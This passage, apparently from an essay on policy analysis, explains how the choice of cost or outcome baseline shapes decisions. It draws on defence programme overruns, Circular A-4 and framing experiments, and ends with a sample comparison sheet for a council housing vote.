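Since 2009, the law has required the department to end a programme after a critical breach unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do the job. Most programmes survive a critical breach. Sentinel, a new intercontinental missile, had one in January 2024. The department certified it that July, with an estimated cost of about $141 billion, 81% above the September 2020 estimate.

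The department can also replace the original baseline after a critical breach. This is reasonable if the old estimate has become useless for managing the programme, but it resets the measured overrun to zero for the programmes that overran most. Congress could avoid this by requiring every later report to include the first estimate alongside the new one, which would take only one extra line in a table.

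### Showing more than one baseline

An approver can also ask for the plan to be measured against several baselines. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this when more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice makes a big difference. Its example is a 1998 regulation on the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency used one baseline based on a literal reading of its 1979 regulation and another based on how it had been applying that regulation. Lenient application had reduced the programme's cost by more than $500 million a year, which a single baseline would have hidden.

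Experiments on wording give some idea of how people respond when they read both descriptions. Druckman's *Evaluating Framing Effects* (2001) repeated the disease problem and added a group that read about both the people saved and the people who would die. This group's preference for the sure programme fell between those of the two groups that read only one description, so each description on its own had shifted people's choices.

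Armstrong and colleagues (2002) found a different pattern among 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. Participants considered a hypothetical preventive operation and saw graphs of how many patients survived over time, how many died, or both. Those who saw only deaths were less likely to want the operation than those who saw only survival or both. People understood the survival graphs better, so some of the difference may have come from correcting a misreading rather than from balancing gains against losses.

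Giving both descriptions stops the proposer from choosing between two wordings, because everyone reads the same text. But neither experiment shows that people then choose without a reference point. In Leong and colleagues' experiment, students who read both descriptions still judged the basketball player by the standard they were given.

It also matters who picks the baselines to show. Suppose an approver feels the housing plan from each baseline shown and takes the average. Nobody has established that people do this, but it is a simple way to see the danger. The 1992 estimates then give:

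| Baselines shown | Plan | Rejection | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 40 | 1.5 | 12.8 | reject |
| 0 and 100 | −27.3 | −28.5 | accept |
| 40 and 100 | −48.8 | −41.3 | reject |
| 0, 40 and 100 | −24.9 | −19.0 | reject |

A proposer could look balanced by comparing its plan with both today's figure and last year's promise, and still win approval by leaving out what would happen if the plan were rejected. The approver should therefore choose the set of baselines before seeing the proposal.

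Showing only end states keeps the proposer's baseline out of the proposal, but the approver will still bring one, as Baillon and colleagues' subjects apparently did. The subjects' two most common rules would put it at 0 or 40 homes here, and the plan fails from either baseline. End states are the right place to start, but an approver who considers nothing else may never notice which baseline determined the decision.

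### A comparison sheet

The sheet below combines these remedies for the council deciding on the housing plan. The council writes it, and the housing department may correct facts on it but can't add or remove rows. The auditor, the range of forecasts and the 50% threshold are invented for the example.

| What the council needs to know | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance of success it would accept when rejection leaves 40 homes, written down before it reads the proposal | 50% |
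| End states if it accepts | 100 homes (40% chance) or 0 homes (60% chance) |
| End state if it rejects | 40 homes, from the modest scheme |
| Who made the forecasts | Plan: the housing department, which wants approval. Rejection: the town's auditor, who gains nothing either way |
| Plausible range for rejection | 30 to 45 homes |
| Plan minus rejection | 60 more homes if it succeeds, 40 fewer if it fails, no difference on average |
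| Average difference across the range for rejection | From 10 more homes to 5 fewer |
| Measured from today (0 homes) | Plan: gain of 100 or no change. Rejection: gain of 40 |
| Measured from rejection (40 homes) | Plan: gain of 60 or loss of 40. Rejection: no change |
| Measured from last year's promise (100 homes) | Plan: no change or loss of 100. Rejection: loss of 60 |
| First target, and every later change to it | 100 homes, promised last year. No changes |
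| Costs and benefits other than homes | Price of each option, roadworks |
| What to check after the decision | Homes finished after three years, here and in similar towns that chose a modest scheme |

The first row matters most for felt value. The plan's 40% chance is below the 50% the council wanted, so the council should reject the plan unless the other costs and benefits favour it. If a member now wants to accept because the town "can't fall short of its promise", the sheet shows that the chances and the end states haven't changed since that member agreed to 50%. The member may still have a good reason to accept. If families have already made plans around the 100 homes, for example, breaking the promise would harm them, and the council should add that harm to the sheet as a separate item.

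The range of outcomes if the council rejects the plan matters more for establishing the facts. If the modest scheme would produce only 30 homes, the plan would produce 10 more on average, so the council might pay for a second forecast before voting. If it accepts the plan, the similar towns in the last row will be its best evidence of what would have happened after a rejection.
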